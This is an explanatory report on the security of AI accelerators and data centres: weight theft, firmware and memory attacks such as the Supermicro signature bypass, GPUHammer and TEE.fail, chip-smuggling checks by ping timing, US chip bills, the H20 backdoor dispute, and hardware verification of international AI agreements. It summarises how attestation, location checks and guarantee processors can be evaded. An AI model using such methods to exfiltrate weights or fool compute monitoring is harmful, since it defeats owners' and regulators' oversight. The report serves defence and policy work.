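The most valuable thing in an AI data centre is usually the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. An attacker who controlled a server could copy it out in about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. A Trojan that leaked data through tiny changes in power use might manage 1,000 bits a second, which would take more than 250 years. But the same Trojan could leak a 256-bit encryption key in under a second, and an attacker who can get the encrypted weights by other means needs only the key. Limits on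 outgoing traffic therefore protect weights much better than they protect keys.

Someone could also corrupt training. A change that ruined the model would be obvious, but occasional wrong results could pass for ordinary faults. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia accelerators, and attributed six of them to hardware that produced wrong results without any error signal. At the same rate per accelerator, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 interruptions a day. Engineers who are used to that many failures may not investigate each one as possible sabotage.

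Disabling the cluster takes the least skill, because an attacker only needs to reach the management controllers and stop the servers from starting, which doesn't require understanding the model.

### Where researchers have found weaknesses

The documented flaws are mostly in firmware and memory. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's management firmware that let attackers get in over the network without a password and then restart servers endlessly or overwrite their firmware. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use.

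Signature checks on firmware can fail too. Nvidia's security researchers found a way to get malicious firmware past the signature check on some Supermicro management controllers, and Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025. That September, the security company Binarly showed how to get round the fix. A firmware file contained a list of the regions the controller should check. An attacker could add a different list that directed the check to untouched copies of the genuine code, while the controller ran the altered code. A controller with this flaw could seem to pass the electricity company's signature test by refusing a plainly unsigned file, yet still accept a carefully altered one.

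The best evidence on accelerator memory comes from GPUHammer, a 2025 experiment at the University of Toronto. The researchers repeatedly read the same rows of memory on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card very rapidly, which can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change a stored bit. One changed bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 percent to below 1 percent. Error-correcting memory stops the attack they demonstrated but can reduce speed by up to 10 percent. They saw no such changes on the H100, a data-centre accelerator with a different kind of memory. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about how easily someone could change a bit in a data-centre chip than about the damage a changed bit could do.

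An attacker with physical access to a server can defeat some stronger protections. "Confidential computing" encrypts a customer's data to stop even the data centre's operator from reading it, and uses attestation to prove that the protection is on. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that an attacker could extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems by placing a device costing under $1,000 between a server's memory and its board. The attacker could then use those keys to fake the protection of an Nvidia accelerator as well. A company that owns its building can guard against this with locks and cameras, but one that rents accelerators has to trust the data centre's operator to do so.

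None of these cases involved altered silicon. They suggest that a buyer should spend first on firmware, memory settings and physical security, which are also much easier to check than the dies.

### A buyer of 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a company buys 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, for a total of $4 billion. If it sets aside half a percent of that for checks, it can spend $20 million, or $200 per accelerator.

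This is enough for a large sample. Destroying 299 chips, the number calculated earlier as needed to detect a change in 1 percent of them, would cost about $12 million. The obstacle is the laboratory's time. The two dies have a combined area of roughly 1,600 square millimetres, so at the microscope speed assumed earlier for newer chips, photographing a single layer of one accelerator would take one microscope about 100 years. The buyer would also have no layout to compare the pictures with.

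Other technical checks don't need the layout:

| Check | How many units | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | All | Fakes, wrong firmware | Trojans in the masks, stolen keys |
| The same long calculation on every accelerator | All | Units that compute differently | A Trojan that waits, or is in every unit |
| Reading firmware directly from the board's memory chips | A sample from each batch | Altered management firmware | Flaws in the genuine firmware |
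| X-rays and photographs of boards | A sample from each batch | Added or replaced components | Changes inside a chip |
| Opening chips and comparing selected areas | A few | Swapped or relabelled dies | Changes in the masks |

Comparing calculations is especially useful in a large cluster, because the buyer has 100,000 copies of the same chip. Engineers have to fix the order of the arithmetic first, since rounding can otherwise produce slightly different answers on fault-free chips. They should repeat the comparison during training with batches of real work, because a Trojan might detect a standard test.

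Audits are harder to arrange because the buyer has limited leverage. The $4 billion order would be less than 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, and other customers are waiting for the same chips. AMD, Google and Amazon also design accelerators, but switching to them would mean rewriting software. It would also seldom change the foundry, because TSMC makes most of those chips too.

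The buyer has more leverage over the server makers, which compete to assemble very similar racks. It can make an audit of the assembly plant a condition of the order, and can choose who writes the management firmware. Fortunately, that is where many of the documented flaws are. From Nvidia itself, it can reasonably ask for answers to a few precise questions:

- Which firmware can Nvidia update, and can the customer require its own signature as well?
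- Has an independent laboratory read the firmware's source code, and which version did it read?
- What data can the accelerator or its software send to Nvidia, and can the customer switch this off?
- Can anyone outside the customer's organisation stop or slow the accelerator?
- Where did each batch of dies and memory come from, and will Nvidia announce changes?

The legal assessment can concentrate on the United States, where Nvidia is subject to orders about its firmware, and Taiwan, where most of the manufacturing is done. American law can also cut off replacements for buyers outside the United States. A contract that guarantees spare parts gives them little protection if the US government refuses an export licence.

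### What data-centre standards require

Buyers can take some requirements from published standards instead of drafting them all. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for AI model weights, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 organised criminals and insiders, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought reaching level 5 would probably require help from national security agencies. The levels serve the same purpose as NSA's three levels for military chips, but they start from the value of the weights.

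NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more useful for writing a contract. It includes controls on detecting tampering, inspecting components and preventing counterfeits. The August 2025 edition added controls on secure updates and on finding the root cause of software failures. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in April 2025 and a European standard based on them in January 2026. These cover the supply chain and infrastructure as well as the model.

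A data centre could meet all of these and still contain a Trojan, because they mostly specify what the operator must do and don't give a method for examining a processor die. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, deals more directly with chips. Under its S.A.F.E. programme, approved laboratories review device firmware and publish short reports that name the exact version reviewed. Its members AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also started Caliptra, an open design for the block that checks firmware and signs attestations. A buyer can require both S.A.F.E. reviews and Caliptra in a tender. Cloud companies buy the most accelerators, so smaller buyers gain most by asking for what those companies have already obtained.

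### Where is the chip, and who uses it?

A government that restricts exports may be sure that an accelerator is genuine but still need to know whether somebody has moved it to China. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025.

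The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling went unnoticed. Court cases and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. If these schemes had moved 50,000 chips, for example, the total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggling stayed hidden and 500,000 if 90 percent did.

Smuggling is easy partly because the designer often doesn't sell to the final user. The chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom could divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also examines who owns an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips.

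A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in a Malaysian data centre over the internet while every chip stays at the location given in its export licence. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the US Commerce Department in November 2026 restricted sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, and required licences for five more countries. Enforcing such a rule depends more on customer records and ownership checks than on anything in the chip.

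Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that software called Fleet Intelligence helps detect smuggling and that Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Customers Nvidia did not suspect could still have diverted many chips. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, argues that Nvidia "grew rich without knowing where its chips went".

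### Finding a chip by timing its answers

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how, in the past, a company could have its employees follow a shipment from the factory and account for every crate. This is expensive and ends when the chips are delivered. *Tracking AI Chips* (October 2026) compares ways of checking on them afterwards. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University wrote the study, and Feldgoise explained it in Tavenner's interview.

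A method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable to pass their test.

| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and counts the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory software | A program reports which chips the owner has | No |
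| Satellite positioning | A receiver works out its position from GPS | No |
| Network topology | Software infers the place from nearby networks | No |
| Ping | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Yes |

All the rejected methods fall short on security, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify.

A ping works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. If t is the round-trip time and c the speed of light, the chip can be no further away than

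d = c × t / 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply in little more than a millisecond to show that a chip wasn't across the border, and ordinary network delays can exceed that.

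The CSET researchers compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This result is fairly convincing because it held in so many scenarios, though they all come from one model. The simulations also don't show how much smuggling pings would prevent. Feldgoise says the deterrent effect is unknowable and that pings have serious limitations. The researchers recommend that the government at first allow any method that meets the four criteria, and use inspections to follow up suspicious results.

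A smuggled chip can avoid being located by staying offline. Its failure to respond gives investigators a lead, but broken and stored chips don't respond either. If 2 percent of 100,000 legitimate accelerators were out of use, investigators would have 2,000 of these to rule out. The server also locates the key, which may not be in the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key and use it to respond from a computer in the approved place. They propose identifying the chip by its physical peculiarities instead, and re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. They would still need to show that this works for hundreds of thousands of chips as they age.

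The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended a gentler version, in which software lets the owner prove that a chip is not in China. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* likewise favours methods that governments could introduce within about a year.

### The American bills

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks. The bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

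The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported products. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them, just as a supplier can prepare for an announced audit.

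The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

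The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. It takes language from the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in sales of AI chips to China, and the Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported on 8 December that the House could vote within days. The bill also needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature, so chip buyers do not yet have a legal duty to accept location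 checks.

### The Nvidia H20 dispute

Buyers in China had reacted to the Chip Security Act long before it neared a final vote. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker accelerator, to sell there under American rules. The United States stopped those sales in April 2025 and told Nvidia in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip.

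The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and statements by American AI experts that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no test result, firmware analysis or suspicious circuit. On 10 August a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster went further, saying that the H20 could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor. It also said that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and that consumers could choose not to buy it.

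Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", which CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws. He distinguished a built-in kill switch from a phone's tracking feature, which is optional software that the user controls.

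Neither side offered evidence from the chip itself. Nvidia wanted to sell the H20, and the Chinese government wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so each had a reason for its position whatever the H20 contained. The regulator's first reason was true, but it concerned a bill to put trackers in future chips. Congress has not passed that bill, so it is not evidence of a tracker in the H20, which is already on sale.

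It can still affect what a buyer should expect from the next firmware update. Both sides also blurred the difference between a ping, which requires the chip to sign a number on request, and a kill switch, which requires it to shut down on command. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A Chinese buyer might reply that the clause does not forbid a kill switch, and that Congress can amend the law.

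American authorities then made the suspicion more plausible. In mid-August Reuters reported that they had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought were likely to be diverted to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays the report and names Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD among the manufacturers. A tracker in a shipment is not a backdoor in a chip, but installing a tracker requires access to the goods in transit, which NSA also had when it intercepted routers. A buyer who finds a tracker cannot know whether anything else was added. The electricity company's rule against components missing from the parts list would require it to reject a server with a hidden tracker, even if the tracker only reported its location.

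Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, and Nvidia asked some suppliers to pause work on it. The United States later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, but *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that this did not appear to be changing China's push to replace American technology. Security may therefore have been only part of the reason for rejecting the H20. Beijing also objects to US chip restrictions more broadly. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China condemned the measures in the US defence bill.

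The dispute also matters to buyers outside China. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) describes mandated tracking as a new attack surface (extra code that an intruder could exploit). CSIS asks whether built-in controls will preserve trust in American technology. The exporter could reduce both concerns by publishing the location code, letting customers install it themselves and limiting it to sending signed replies. Customers could then check that the code accepts no other commands. This would not satisfy a government that objects to any American control, but it would give other buyers evidence from the product itself.

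### When rival states rely on the same chip

The United States and China might one day agree to limits on AI, such as testing a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Each would want proof that the other was complying, and some of that proof could come from the chips. An ordinary buyer can fall back on the supplier's reputation and the law of its country. Under such an agreement, however, the state that wants to cheat may control the supplier, so almost all the evidence would have to come from the hardware or from people whom both sides can question.

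*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The study covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others.

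| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Record and sign what the chip computes | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against a hostile supplier |
| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Physical sensors | Compare power use with the declared work | Needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers for analysis |
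| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon, effectiveness unclear |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Search for hidden data centres and violations | Already exists, but others can't easily check its findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. One open problem is checking that a scanned chip matches its published design, which requires the same microscope comparison on chips far more advanced than those in the public trials. Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because inspectors can attach them to untrusted accelerators. The inspectors then need to trust only the taps and sensors, which can be simpler than the accelerators and made with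 an older manufacturing process.

### Untrusted designers and shared keys

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, explores a different arrangement, in which a small "guarantee processor" would sit beside the accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would check what the accelerator does and produce statements that others can verify. In some versions it could also enforce agreed rules.

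Rivals would first have to agree on the security module's design. They could review an existing design, but Aarne and Petrie think commercial modules are likely to be too weak, because manufacturers built them in a hurry and to resist less dangerous attackers. Open designs such as Caliptra would be a better start. Even a published design can hide a subtle weakness, so suspicious states might insist on designing a new module together and justifying every choice.

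If the blocs can't cooperate that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed. A backdoor in one processor would fail unless the other had it too. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, provided the blocs don't collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the extra cost from, say, 5 percent of the accelerator's price to 10 percent. But both blocs would still have to trust whatever compares the results, as well as the enclosure around it. A state could also stop its rival's data centres by deliberately making its own processor give a different result.

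The keys raise a similar problem, because whoever can sign the guarantee processor's firmware can change what it reports. One solution is to split the signing key so that several people must act together. Suppose there are five keyholders, two from each bloc and one from a neutral country, and any four can sign. One bloc and the neutral keyholder make only three, so they can't push through an update without the other bloc. But either bloc can also block an urgent security fix by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider unanimous approval, large majorities and time-limited updates for changes to the rules that the chips enforce.

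Inspectors from both blocs should also watch each chip generate its own key for signing reports. The state being inspected could still try to extract the key later. TEE.fail describes an attack that used a $1,000 device, and a state would have far better equipment and years with the chips in its own buildings. The enclosure must therefore erase the key when someone opens it, and inspectors must return to check the enclosures.

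### Random samples and registries

Aarne and Petrie would place representatives of each bloc in the factory and have independent testers check every guarantee processor. Inspectors would also test perhaps one finished device in 1,000 much more thoroughly. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). Sampling three in 1,000 would raise the chance to 95 percent. Inspectors would still have to recognise the device as compromised, which is doubtful for changes in the silicon. Aarne and Petrie would also do the most expensive imaging on only some of the sampled chips. If inspectors sampled one device in 1,000 and imaged a tenth of those, the chance of imaging an altered chip would be about 10 percent.

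Sampling works better against cheating that requires many compromised chips. Secretly training a large model does, so sampling has a good chance of catching it. Stealing a model may take only one compromised chip, and the chance of sampling that one is 0.1 percent. Aarne and Petrie want devices assigned to customers at random, to make it harder for anyone to arrange to receive a compromised batch.

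Inspecting the declared chips is pointless if a state has enough undeclared ones. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. Inspectors could compare a factory's output with the registry and visit data centres to find the registered chips. The registry could probably exclude consumer graphics cards, so that a huge number of less important chips wouldn't need to be registered.

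The registry would be weakest at the start, because it would have to include accelerators bought before records began and hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips whose owners have good reason to hide them. A state could use these chips without a guarantee processor. Intelligence agencies would have to look for the data centres that house them, and large ones are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Aarne and Petrie believe that a basic version of the system could grow fairly quickly and that very high assurance is achievable with enough time. Until then, an agreement would have to depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which need the least new technology.
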